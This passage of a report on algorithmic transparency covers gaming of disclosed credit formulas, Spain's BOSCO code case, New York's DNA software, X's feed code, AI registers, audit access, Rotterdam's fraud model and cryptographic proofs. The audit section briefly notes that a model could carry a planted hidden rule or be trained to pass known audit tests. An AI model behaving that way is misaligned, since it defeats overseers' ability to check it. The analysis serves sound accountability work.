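
In the standard formula for income, each text sent reduced the reward by 0.395 cents, and *c* for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week. Each call made added 0.625 cents, but *c* for calls was 0.48, so the model predicts only about one extra call. The new formula cut the penalty for a text to 0.107 cents, which lowers the prediction to three fewer texts a week.

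If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the formula could allow for it. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their habits as those at the 10th, so the number of texts came to depend partly on skill at gaming. When the new formula was public, its typical error was $4.13, 9.3% above the error of the standard formula when that was kept secret. The 2020 draft put the difference at about 8%.

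The 23% and 9% figures are not general estimates of the loss from openness. The phone data predicted income and intelligence very weakly, and the rewards were small. Someone who wanted a large loan would try harder and might have months to practise. But a formula with three features is much easier to game than one with forty. When participants could see both formulas, the new one's advantage over the standard one was clear only across all the challenges together. For the income challenge alone, it could have been chance.

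The experiment shows that secrecy can work, at least for a while. People who didn't know the formula mostly changed their habits in the wrong direction. The experiment also shows that an organisation can often reduce the harm from disclosure by choosing variables that are harder to fake.

### Who benefits from secrecy

Secrecy shields the organisation that asks for it from criticism. Cofone and Strandburg base their argument on this conflict of interest, which economists call a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal who can't easily check its work. They regard the public as the principal of government agencies, and also of banks, landlords and employers wherever the law gives them a public duty, such as not to discriminate.

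The bank, for instance, loses money when a borrower defaults. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses a little profit, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a car and get to work. The bank therefore has a strong reason to avoid lending to people who will default and much less reason to look for people it refused by mistake. Similarly, an official who decides on bail may worry more about releasing one person who reoffends than about detaining many who wouldn't have, because only the first mistake is likely to be reported in the news.

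An organisation that has cut corners in this way is unlikely to give that as its reason for secrecy, and will cite gaming or trade secrets instead. Cofone and Strandburg think that organisations will overstate these concerns, and that lawmakers should not let them decide for themselves what to disclose. They don't claim that the concerns are always a pretext.

Their test starts with the system's rates of false positives and false negatives. Publishing these rates gives almost no help to anyone trying to game or copy the system. If both kinds of error are rare in every group, there is little sign of self-serving design, and how much else to disclose can depend on legitimate worries about gaming or copying. If both are common, the organisation should have to justify using the model at all. For the many systems in between, the warning signs are a large imbalance between the two kinds of error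 or a large difference between groups.

Strong warning signs should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of disclosure, meaning that the organisation has to disclose more unless it can show a good reason not to. In a bank's case, this moves the burden of proof to the bank from the applicant, who can't see the model.

### One error rate, two groups

Cofone and Strandburg mention a system that is right 90% of the time overall, but 97% of the time for one group and only 65% for another. Suppose this is the bank's model and there are 10,000 applicants. The bank can estimate how refused applicants would have behaved by lending to a random sample of them.

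| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 7,800 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| Would repay | 7,000 | 1,800 | 8,800 |
| Would repay, but refused | 134 (1.9%) | 700 (38.9%) | 834 (9.5%) |
| Would default | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Would default, but accepted | 100 (12.5%) | 70 (17.5%) | 170 (14.2%) |
| All errors | 234 (3%) | 770 (35%) | 1,004 (10%) |

The bank could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, even though it refuses almost two in five reliable borrowers in group B, compared with fewer than one in fifty in group A.

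A gap in error rates doesn't by itself prove bad design. When groups have different default rates, a score that means the same thing for everyone will usually produce different error rates, and the bank could point out that 18% of group B default, against 10% of group A. But that defence doesn't fit the figures in this example, because a refusal means something quite different in the two groups. Of the 834 people the bank refused in group A, 700 (84%) would have defaulted, compared with only 330 (32%) of the 1,030 it refused in group B.

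The presumption would now apply, and the bank would have to explain itself. Perhaps people in group B have shorter credit histories and better data would cost more than the loans are worth, or perhaps the bank never tried to get better data. To find out which, a regulator or auditor would need to see the variables, the training data and the bank's own tests, which the bank could hand over in confidence. Applicants in group B would need to know what counted against them, and the public would need only the table and a summary of the findings. The EU's Court of Justice has endorsed a version of this approach. It requires firms that claim trade secrecy to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the applicant may see.

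The proposal has gaps. Cofone and Strandburg leave it to experts and politics to decide how large a disparity is "strong", and they assume that a regulator who receives the information will use it well. The error profile is also more useful for deciding what to investigate than for assigning fault, because a lopsided profile can be the right choice, as they acknowledge. For example, wrongly denying food stamps to a hungry family is almost certainly worse than wrongly granting them to a family that could manage without.

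### Fraud detection and security

The case for secrecy is strongest when a model is meant to catch professional cheats. A bank's fraud detector might flag a new account that receives several transfers from abroad and is emptied within an hour. A criminal who knew this could wait two hours. Waiting is easy and nearly free, and the fraud is just as harmful, so all four conditions for gaming hold. Tax audits and airport screening raise the same problem. Publishing the model's weights would be even worse, because criminals could then test thousands of variations on their own computers until they found one the model didn't flag. If they have to test them on the live system, the bank has a chance to notice.

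Losses from gaming can be large. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Colombia, where the government let local officials see the rule that determined who was eligible for a social programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The officials were in a position to help others exploit the rule, so the case shows the need for care in deciding who sees a rule as well as whether to disclose it.

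The alternatives to secrecy also have limits. A formula designed to withstand gaming depends on good estimates of how much effort or money each trick takes, and a fraudster may invent a trick that the estimates don't cover. If the bank instead retrains the model after each wave of fraud, it learns only from losses it has already suffered. The model's performance may also never stabilize. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, repeated retraining did about as well as their robust formula after four rounds and then started to get worse.

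But secrets leak, and determined people can work them out. The same economists retell a news report about a scam artist who studied a digital lender for months, using 30 SIM cards to see which patterns of phone use got loans approved. He took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Secrecy had slowed him down, but it also kept honest applicants from learning why the lender had refused them, and few of them would have run similar tests to find out.

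The security argument is also much weaker for systems that only apply published rules. Spain's Supreme Court overrode objections based on security and intellectual property when it ordered access to the code of BOSCO, a hand-coded program that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount. The bank, however, has good reason to hide its fraud detector's warning signs and cut-offs from customers for as long as they work. This doesn't justify hiding them from an auditor, or keeping secret how often the detector freezes honest customers' accounts.

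## Releasing the source code

Some owners give outsiders their source code, either because a court orders it or because they want to show how their system works. How much a reader learns from the code depends mainly on whether people wrote the decision rules or a program learned them from data. The code of a hand-coded system contains the whole rule, while a learned system stores much of it in a separate file of parameters.

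### How a reviewer reads and tests code

A code release is a set of text files containing the program's instructions. It may also include settings such as income limits, the programmers' tests, instructions for building a working copy, and a history of changes. Careful programmers keep passwords and people's records elsewhere, so the owner can release the code without disclosing them.

Suppose a law grants a heating discount to households with an income of up to €15,000, or €20,000 if a member is disabled. Pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their household's income. In plain English, the agency's program goes through these steps:

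1. Look up the household's income in the tax records. If there is no record, set the income to zero.
2. If the income is over €15,000, refuse.
3. If the applicant is a pensioner on the minimum pension, approve.
4. If the household has moved in the past six months, refuse.
5. Approve everyone else.

These five steps contain four faults. Step 2 applies the wrong rule to pensioners, because it refuses a pensioner whose household has €16,000 before step 3 can approve her. The steps omit the higher limit for households with a disabled member. Step 4 is undocumented and has no basis in the law. Step 1 mishandles missing data, since someone without a tax record may have just arrived from abroad to start a well-paid job.

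A reviewer has to compare the program with the law in both directions. If she looks for the code that matches each clause of the law, she will notice the missing limit, which she could easily overlook if she read only the program. She will notice step 4 when she looks for the legal basis of each step in the program.

She can also write a second program directly from the law and run invented households through both. Ten yes/no facts combine in 1,024 ways, and pairing each combination with six incomes around the two limits gives 6,144 households, which a laptop can process in seconds. Wherever the two programs disagree, one of them is wrong or the law is unclear.

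Neither method can replace a record of the run if an applicant wants to know what happened in her own case. The code shows what the program does when a tax record is missing, but not how many applicants this affects.

### BOSCO and the Spanish electricity discount

Spain's *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable consumers. The standard discount is 35%, or 50% for the severely vulnerable, but the lower rate is 42.5% until the end of 2026, according to *Preguntas frecuentes*, an FAQ page from MITECO, the ministry in charge. Since late 2017, a program called BOSCO has decided who qualifies. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO checks them against government databases and returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. BOSCO gives a reason if it couldn't complete the check, but not if it finds that the applicant doesn't qualify.

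People who already had the discount had to reapply by the end of 2018. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received it, while the government had forecast 2.5 million. More than half a million people had their applications rejected, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*. These figures don't measure BOSCO's errors, because many of the rejected applicants may not have qualified and many other people never applied. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public bodies, also blamed the complicated procedure and the lack of information about rejections.

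Civio had worked with the Spanish market regulator on an online tool that let people check whether they were entitled to the discount. Civio then received dozens of calls from people who seemed to qualify but whom BOSCO had turned down. In September 2018 it asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents that explained how it worked. The ministry didn't answer, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the ministry to release everything except the code.

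The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which described what the program did and how, and a list of test cases, which gave the result BOSCO should produce for each type of applicant. Civio concluded from these documents that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows, and that it required large families to give a form of consent that the rules didn't mention. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the Free Software Foundation Europe, describes one complaint from a retired widow. She qualified because of her status even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. This looks like the fault in step 2 of the heating example, although nobody outside the government could check whether the cause was the same.

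Civio therefore found these discrepancies without seeing any code, and it reported them to the government for correction. Good design documents can reveal a wrong rule or a missing case, and they are easier to read than a program. But they describe what the programmers meant to build, so Civio still wanted the code to check whether the program matched the documents and whether it contained other errors.

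### Why the government and two courts refused

The transparency council accepted only one argument against releasing the code, that copyright protected it. It rejected the ministry's appeal to national and public security because the ministry had hardly explained it. When Civio went to court, the government raised security again, this time with two expert reports.

In one report, the official in charge of the ministry's computer systems warned that an attacker could study the code to find a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Staff would find such an attack very hard to detect, according to the report as summarised in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the later judgment of Spain's Supreme Court. The attacker might have time to read or alter applicants' records, which include their income, any disability, and whether they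 are victims of gender-based violence or terrorism. They might also reach other databases, use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency, or impersonate the ministry in scams. In the other report, the National Cryptologic Centre argued more generally that disclosing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe.

A court in Madrid ruled against Civio in December 2021, and the National Court did the same in April 2024. Both relied heavily on the expert reports. The first court also thought Civio didn't need the code, since the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked. It added that anyone who disagreed with a decision could challenge it, whatever software had helped to produce it.

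In *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), Civio replied that the code shouldn't contain the passwords BOSCO uses to reach other databases, and that the government had published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID. The two defeats cost Civio €3,500 in legal costs. Meanwhile, the transparency council had changed its mind about public algorithms and no longer opposed the release.

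### The Supreme Court's judgment

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025, but it agreed with the government on several points. BOSCO is neither a regulation nor an administrative decision, so copyright protects its code. The court also had to accept the lower courts' finding that disclosure creates a security risk, because an appeal of this kind can't reopen questions of fact. But under Spain's transparency law, an authority can't refuse a request just because disclosure puts a protected interest at risk. It has to weigh that risk against the public's interest in the information, and according to the Tribunal Supremo (2025), the lower court had not done so.

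On the public's side, the court took into account that BOSCO decides automatically whether poor households get help with their bills, and that it gives no reasons when it rejects them. This makes a refusal hard to challenge and a mistake in the program hard to notice. The court also pointed out that an error in an automated system has a "multiplier effect", since the program repeats it for everyone in the same position. No independent authority checked such programs at the time.

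The court gave the copyright argument little weight in comparison. Copyright rewards creators and helps them recover their investment, but the state had built BOSCO for a public task and wasn't competing in a market with it. The court thought safeguards could easily reduce any remaining risk. For example, the government could forbid Civio to share the code or use it for other purposes, or require it to keep what it learned confidential.

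The court objected mainly that the security argument would apply to every program. If the general risk of disclosure were enough, no one could obtain source code from a Spanish authority, and the legislature had not written such an exception. The risk also seemed limited, because the code contained no applicants' data and the government's lawyers had described BOSCO as a merely auxiliary tool. The court added that openness might improve security, because programmers take more care and outsiders can report flaws, but it presented this benefit as no less hypothetical than the harm. The judgment therefore establishes that the government had given too little reason to think releasing BOSCO's code was dangerous, but not that releasing it is safe.

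Finally, the court ruled that the two documents were not enough, because a description of the program's functions doesn't let anyone check "exactly and in detail" whether its instructions follow the law. This reasoning fits BOSCO well because people wrote its rules by translating a decree into code. Anyone who has the code has the decision rule and can compare it with the decree line by line.

The judgment uses "algorithm" and "source code" almost interchangeably, and it treats the parameters set by the code as the reasons for an automated decision. This would be wrong for a learned system, because the code doesn't include the learned parameters.

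### After the judgment

The order gives Civio access to the code but doesn't require the government to publish it. Civio (2025) still regards the ruling as a precedent for any public program that affects citizens' rights, and the court's general reasoning supports that reading. The court held that automated decisions by public authorities call for transparency and that this "may" require access to the code, so other cases could have different outcomes.

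Civio wrote in its management report for 2025 that it had still not received the code by the end of the year, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. Such delays are common in Spain. The same report counts 324 transparency rulings that the central government had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 that regional and local authorities had failed to obey.

By August 2026 Civio was also preparing to test the precedent on other systems. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio had received a €25,000 grant to identify authorities that were not complying with the ruling and to choose two or three cases for possible lawsuits. Its first targets include algorithms in the social security and public employment services.

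BOSCO is thus a better example of how to win access to code than of what a code review can find, because the errors that Civio raised in court were found through complaints and design documents. A DNA program in New York shows what reviewing the code can add.

### The Forensic Statistical Tool

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) was a program that New York City's medical examiner developed to analyse mixtures of DNA from several people, such as traces on a gun that more than one person had handled. It calculated a likelihood ratio, the probability of finding this mixture if the suspect contributed to it divided by the probability if an unknown person did instead. People wrote the formula, but the laboratory estimated some of its rates from experiments.

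The laboratory used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases from 2011 on, and for years it refused to let defence experts see the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence in a gun-possession case, on condition that the experts kept it confidential. Nathaniel Adams, a software engineer who reviewed the code for the defence, found that FST sometimes left part of the evidence out of its calculation without alerting the analyst.

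The program tests several locations in the genome, calculates a ratio for each, and multiplies the ratios. Suppose three locations give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.05. The first two point towards the suspect, the third points away from him, and the product is 10. If the program drops the third location, the result rises to 200, which makes the evidence look twenty times stronger. Dropping a location that points towards the suspect would make the evidence look weaker instead, so the direction of the error depends on the case.

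FST dropped a location when the DNA variants found there together accounted for at least 97% of those in a reference population. The laboratory added this rule after testing the program and obtaining approval from the state's forensic commission. Published descriptions of FST didn't mention the rule, so an expert who relied on them would have assumed that the program used every location.

Jeanna Matthews and colleagues later measured the effect in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019). They found that 104 of 439 samples (24%) from the laboratory's own validation study triggered the hidden rule. This figure is the rate in a test set, not the share of defendants who were wrongly convicted. The rule tended to shift results towards wrongly including people whose DNA was not in the sample. The researchers needed both the code and suitable data to run through it to establish this.

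The medical examiner's office stood by FST, but had already begun replacing it with a commercial program in 2017. That October, Judge Caproni lifted the confidentiality order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which put the code online. In 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without first holding a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method.

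Secrecy kept an undocumented step hidden for about five years. Documents like those Civio received would not have revealed it.

### What the code of a learned system leaves out

A bank's credit model differs from both programs, because two banks could use the same training code and end up with different rules.

Suppose two banks run the same code, a logistic regression with a starting value of −3 and a single variable, the number of missed payments. Each bank trains the model on its own records, which gives a weight of 0.8 per missed payment at the first bank and 0.2 at the second. An applicant with two missed payments has a total of −3 + 2 × 0.8 = −1.4 at the first bank, which the formula converts into a default risk of 20%. At the second bank, she has a total of −2.6 and a risk of 7%. With a cut-off of 9%, the first bank refuses her and the second accepts her, but a reviewer who compared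 only their code would find no difference.

The code is still worth reading. It shows which facts about a borrower go into the model, what the bank counts as a default, how the program handles a blank income field, and what kind of error the training is meant to reduce. It also contains any rules that people added around the score, such as automatic refusal of applicants under 21. A reviewer can find wrong rules and bad data handling in these parts, just as she can in BOSCO.

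But she can't tell from the code how heavily the model weighs each variable, whom it would refuse, or how often it is wrong for different groups. To find out, she needs the parameters, which would let her run the model, and records of real people to run through it. If she has the code and the training data but not the parameters, she can retrain the model. With a simple regression, she should get practically the same weights. A neural network usually starts from random numbers, so her copy may behave a little differently from the bank's. Some auditors and courts avoid this problem by getting access to complete model files.

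### X's recommendation code

The best-known release of code from a large learned system came from Twitter, now X. On 31 March 2023 the company published much of the program that chooses posts for users' main feed. It left out the code for advertising and some of the code for safety and fighting manipulation. It also left out the training data and the about 48 million trained parameters of its main ranking model, a neural network.

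Readers did learn how the parts fit together. The system first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for a user, roughly half from accounts she followed. The network then predicted how likely she was to react to each post in various ways, and the program multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. The company published these weights a few days later. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a report to the moderators −369.

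A post that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185 points. A 0.1% chance that she will report it subtracts 0.369 points, which brings the score below zero. The company explained that it had originally chosen the weights so that each type of reaction would contribute about equally. Replies are much rarer than likes, so a reply got 27 times the weight of a like. Many commentators concluded that a reply was "worth" 27 likes, but this is true only of the weights.

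Nobody outside Twitter could calculate the probabilities, because they came from the network that was missing from the release. Readers therefore knew that the system favored posts likely to get replies, but not which posts it rated as likely to get them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this point in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), and considered the published formula the most informative part of the release.

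The code also contained labels that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and it removed them. The code was consistent with that explanation, but readers couldn't tell from it what employees did with the statistics.

Researchers had to observe the feed to learn how it behaved. Smitha Milli and colleagues asked users to install a browser extension that recorded the posts Twitter chose for them, then compared those posts with the latest ones from the accounts the users followed. Political posts in the chosen feed were more often angry and hostile to the other side. A reader of the code might have suspected this from the emphasis on replies, but couldn't have measured it.

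In January 2026 X published the code of a rebuilt system, which uses a model based on the language model Grok. Its engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-made feature and most hand-written rules, so the model learns to predict what users want to see from their past behaviour. X again left out the full system's trained parameters and the training data, and this time it also withheld the weights for likes, replies and other reactions. The new code is shorter and easier to follow, but it reveals less about why a post appears, because more of the decision depends on what the model has learned.

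### The costs of release

Security is the most serious objection to publishing code. The arguments on both sides of the BOSCO case were mostly general, but the danger depends on the particular program. It is greater if the code contains passwords or known flaws that the agency hasn't fixed, and the agency can correct both before release. An owner can also separate the lines that make the decision from those that handle logins and database connections. Civio asked for only the decision-making lines as a fallback, so that it could at least check whether the program included the legal requirements. A confidential review, like the first one of FST, is even less risky, but it depends on a few experts noticing everything.

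Gaming is a smaller problem for systems like BOSCO than for fraud detectors. BOSCO's conditions are already in a public decree, and an applicant can't easily fake being a widow or having a large family when the program checks official records.

Release also takes continuing work, because programmers change a system whenever the law changes or someone finds a bug. A copy from one date does little to explain decisions made at another. To explain the refusals of 2018, Civio needs the version of BOSCO it requested that year, which was then in use, while someone refused today needs the current version. After its 2023 release, Twitter kept changing the feed but rarely updated the public copy over the next two years.

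The published program may also differ from the one that makes the decisions. An agency might publish a cleaned-up version, forget a file, or apply an urgent correction only to the running system. A reviewer can check for this if the agency lets her build the program from the published code and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the program in use. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the file, and it changes if even one character of the file does. Alternatively, she can run a sample of past applications through the published code and see whether it gives the decisions that people received. Both checks need the agency's cooperation, and the second also requires access to personal records.

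### France's standing duty

In Spain, Civio needed seven years and three courts to establish a right to one program's source code. France has a general rule, the Digital Republic Law of 2016, which includes source code among the government documents that authorities must release in certain circumstances. An authority can still refuse for reasons such as the security of its computer systems, and FSFE notes that French courts have blocked access in some cases since the law came into force. Elsewhere in Europe, requesters may have less legal support. A Dutch court, for example, let parliament withhold the code of an app that only shows live debates.

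The French law also requires larger public bodies to publish the main rules of the algorithms they use for decisions about individuals. They must do this even if no one requests it, and the published rules are useful to people who can't read code. But as with BOSCO's design documents, readers have to trust that the program follows the rules.

France's tax authority voluntarily published the source code of its income-tax program in 2016, shortly before the law passed. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko, reports that the published files were not enough to reproduce people's tax bills. For some households, the authority ran the published rules several times with different inputs, and the program that controlled those runs was missing. The researchers reconstructed it and checked their version against the authority's private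 tests. Outsiders therefore needed the authority's help to confirm that they had the complete program, even though the system was hand-coded and all its rules came from public law.

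## Partial access: public registers, auditors and courts

The researchers who rebuilt France's tax calculation had access to the tax authority's private tests, but the public did not. A system's owner can grant partial access in many ways, from a short public notice that the system exists to a full inspection by experts who promise confidentiality. Cofone and Strandburg argue that how much access the owner must give should depend on the system's error rates.

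### Public registers

A public register lists the algorithms or AI systems that authorities use. An entry for a welfare-fraud model might give its name, the department that runs it, its purpose, the type of technology and whether it is in use. A resident who reads the entry learns that the model exists and whom to ask about it, but not whether it has scored her.

The OECD surveyed 36 countries and found that 35 used AI somewhere in government. Only three reported a mandatory list of uses, and another ten kept lists that agencies could contribute to voluntarily. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites these figures and compares 16 registers and inventories containing 8,368 entries in total. The entries cover 72 countries, but 3,611 entries come from the US federal inventory alone.

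Das and Guha grouped the registers' questions into 23 fields and checked which fields each register included.

| Field | Registers that include it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| System name, responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, stage of development or use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
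| How to appeal | 1 (US) |

Agencies often leave fields blank. The US inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, and agencies filled in 54.9% of them on average. Argentina's entries were complete, but its register has only five fields, so a typical US entry, with 11 or 12 fields filled in, still contains about twice as much information. The appeals field is one of those that US agencies often skip.

The registers are also hard to compare. On average, two registers have only about half of their combined fields in common. Some list mainly working systems (91% of the Dutch entries), while others include many that are still in development (45% in the US), so a longer list doesn't prove that a government uses more AI.

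To check coverage, Das and Guha compared national registers with international collections. The Dutch register had 1,507 entries and a European collection, Public Sector Tech Watch, had 168 for the Netherlands, but Das and Guha could match only nine. Norway had the largest overlap, with 48 matches, which made up 74% of the European collection's Norwegian entries but only 27% of those in Norway's own register. They accepted only matches they could verify, and some systems probably appear in both lists under different names. Even so, the lack of an entry is weak evidence that an authority has no such system.

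### What an auditor can find out

An auditor needs access to the system itself, or at least to its records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With query access, the auditor submits inputs and sees the outputs. (The paper calls this "black-box access", a term that refers to what the auditor may see, not to how complex the model is.) With full access to the model, the auditor also gets the parameters and can follow every intermediate step. The third kind is access to information from outside the model, such as the training data, code, documentation and the owner's internal tests.

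Queries are enough for many useful tests. At the bank, the auditor could submit the same loan application twice with different postcodes and see whether the score changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works with any type of model. Queries can reveal a very simple model completely. If the bank reports exact scores, an auditor can work out all 21 numbers in its twenty-variable linear score with 21 queries. She submits one applicant with "no" for every fact, then twenty more, each with a single "yes" for a different fact.

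Casper and colleagues object that querying a complex model can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Suppose the auditor tests 3,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no absurd decisions. Since 0.999^3000 is about 5%, she can be 95% confident that such decisions affect fewer than one applicant in 1,000. But if someone has planted a rule that approves a combination of facts found in one applicant in a million, her chance of hitting it is only 0.3%. The bank could also train the model to pass her tests if it knew them in advance.

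With the parameters, the auditor can search for failures more systematically. In a neural network, she can calculate which small changes to an input would change the output most, and repeat this until she finds an input that produces a bad decision. Casper and colleagues take most of their evidence for this from image and language models. The advantage is smaller for a forest of decision trees, because its output moves in jumps and most tiny changes to an input have no effect. If the model were a single small tree, she could find the planted rule by reading it.

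Other questions depend on records outside the model.

| Question about the bank's model | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does changing only the postcode change the score? | Queries |
| How often would it refuse people in group B? | Queries and realistic applicants |
| Could a rare combination of facts trigger a hidden rule? | Parameters, and a model simple enough to search |
| How many reliable borrowers does it refuse? | Records of who repaid, including some people it would refuse |
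| Did the bank know about a fault before launch? | Internal test reports |

Model owners worry that auditors will leak what they see. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the owner's server without copying the parameters, or having them work at the owner's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards could follow those in financial auditing, such as confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. Remote access is difficult to secure, however, because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters.

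Courts can impose similar conditions, as the federal judge did when she first let defence experts read the code of New York's DNA program. EU data-protection law also provides for private review by a court or authority. But a court normally acts only when somebody brings a case, and that person may have to pay for an expert.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam gave outsiders unusually extensive access to its machine-learning model for welfare fraud. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Some investigations were document checks, but others involved home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

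Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested information about such models from governments across Europe. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that getting the material from Rotterdam took almost two years. The city first released the training code, a list of variables with their relative importance, its own evaluations and a handbook, and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file containing the charts accidentally included the individual records, without names or postcodes.

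Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, or as many as 4,500 questions in all. Its 315 variables included age, gender, languages and case workers' comments on people's appearance. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city referred the highest-scoring 10% for investigation. Amsterdam later designed a more readable welfare model with 15 variables, according to Lighthouse Reports.

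The journalists ran two kinds of test. The first compared how often the model flagged different groups in the actual records. Men and women have what statisticians call statistical parity if

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man).

A difference between men's and women's scores could come from gender itself or from other facts that vary with it. For the second test, the journalists therefore made two copies of the records, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. They could do this with unlimited queries and realistic records, without reading the 500 trees.

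The two tests gave different results for parents. In the actual records, parents were almost 1.7 times as common among flagged people as in the data overall. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share above the cut-off was only 1.09 times the usual 10%. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts about parents, such as their past relationships. The first test understated the effect of being a woman. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender made a difference of almost 0.02 and made women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

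Language had a larger effect. When the journalists changed all the relevant variables from good Dutch to poor Dutch, people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged. When they combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. Some of the altered records described improbable people, such as a person over 60 with a young child, but the journalists repeated the tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results.

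The data and documents revealed problems that queries alone would not have. Age was by far the most important variable, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city's code contained a script to check for disparities between groups, but the city confirmed that it hadn't used the script.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule. If the model raised that rate by half, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 rule-breakers instead of 210, and the other 685 people would have broken no rules. One expert reviewer, Margaret Mitchell, looked at the city's accuracy chart and called the model "essentially random guessing".

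The journalists never got the labels that recorded who had committed fraud, so they could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether those groups broke the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them. The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It attributed the suspension in 2021 to bias it had been unable to remove. A news story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund instead links the suspension to government-backed auditors, who had found that residents couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them.

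### Proving that everyone faced the same model

An auditor usually has to take the owner's word that the model she tests is the one in use. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to check this without making the model public. At the bank, it would work like this:

1. Before it decides any applications, the bank combines its model file with a long random number, calculates a digital fingerprint of the result and publishes the fingerprint. This is a cryptographic commitment. The bank can't later find another model with the same fingerprint, and the random number stops outsiders from guessing simple models until one matches.
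2. When the bank refuses an applicant, it gives her a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is "the model with the published fingerprint puts this applicant's data above the cut-off".
3. She, or a program acting for her, checks the proof against the fingerprint and her own data. If every applicant's proof passes with the same fingerprint, the bank has used the same model for all of them.

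To produce a proof, the bank rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of small equations and encodes them as polynomials, which are sums of powers of a variable. Certain polynomials are identical exactly when the calculation is correct. Two different polynomials whose highest power is one million can agree at no more than one million points. The check compares them at a random point from perhaps 2^128 possibilities, so a false calculation has less than one chance in 10^32 of passing. The bank also mixes in random numbers so that the values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights.

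Producing a proof takes much more computing than running the model. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020), Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues took 250 seconds to prove the accuracy of a decision tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 records. This works out to a twentieth of a second per record, which a bank could easily manage. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Newer methods and hardware have probably shortened these times.

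Proving how a model was trained is harder. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image network with ten million parameters. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days.

A proof that everyone faced the same model doesn't show that the model is any good. Rotterdam could have proved that it ranked all its welfare recipients with one fixed model, and the model would still have penalised people for poor Dutch. The proof also doesn't show that the input was correct. If the credit bureau sends someone else's file, the bank can still prove that it scored that file properly, and the applicant will notice the mistake only if she sees the data. The proof doesn't cover a loan officer's decision to override the score either.

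The bank could use the same technique to prove its error rates for different groups, but somebody has to choose the test records. If the bank chooses them, it can pick easy cases, and even if it only knows them in advance, it can train the model to do well on them.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to disclose more about systems that could do more harm. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about individuals and organisations. The government amended it on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

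A department starts by answering a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level:

| Impact level | Risk score | Peer review before launch |
|---|---|---|
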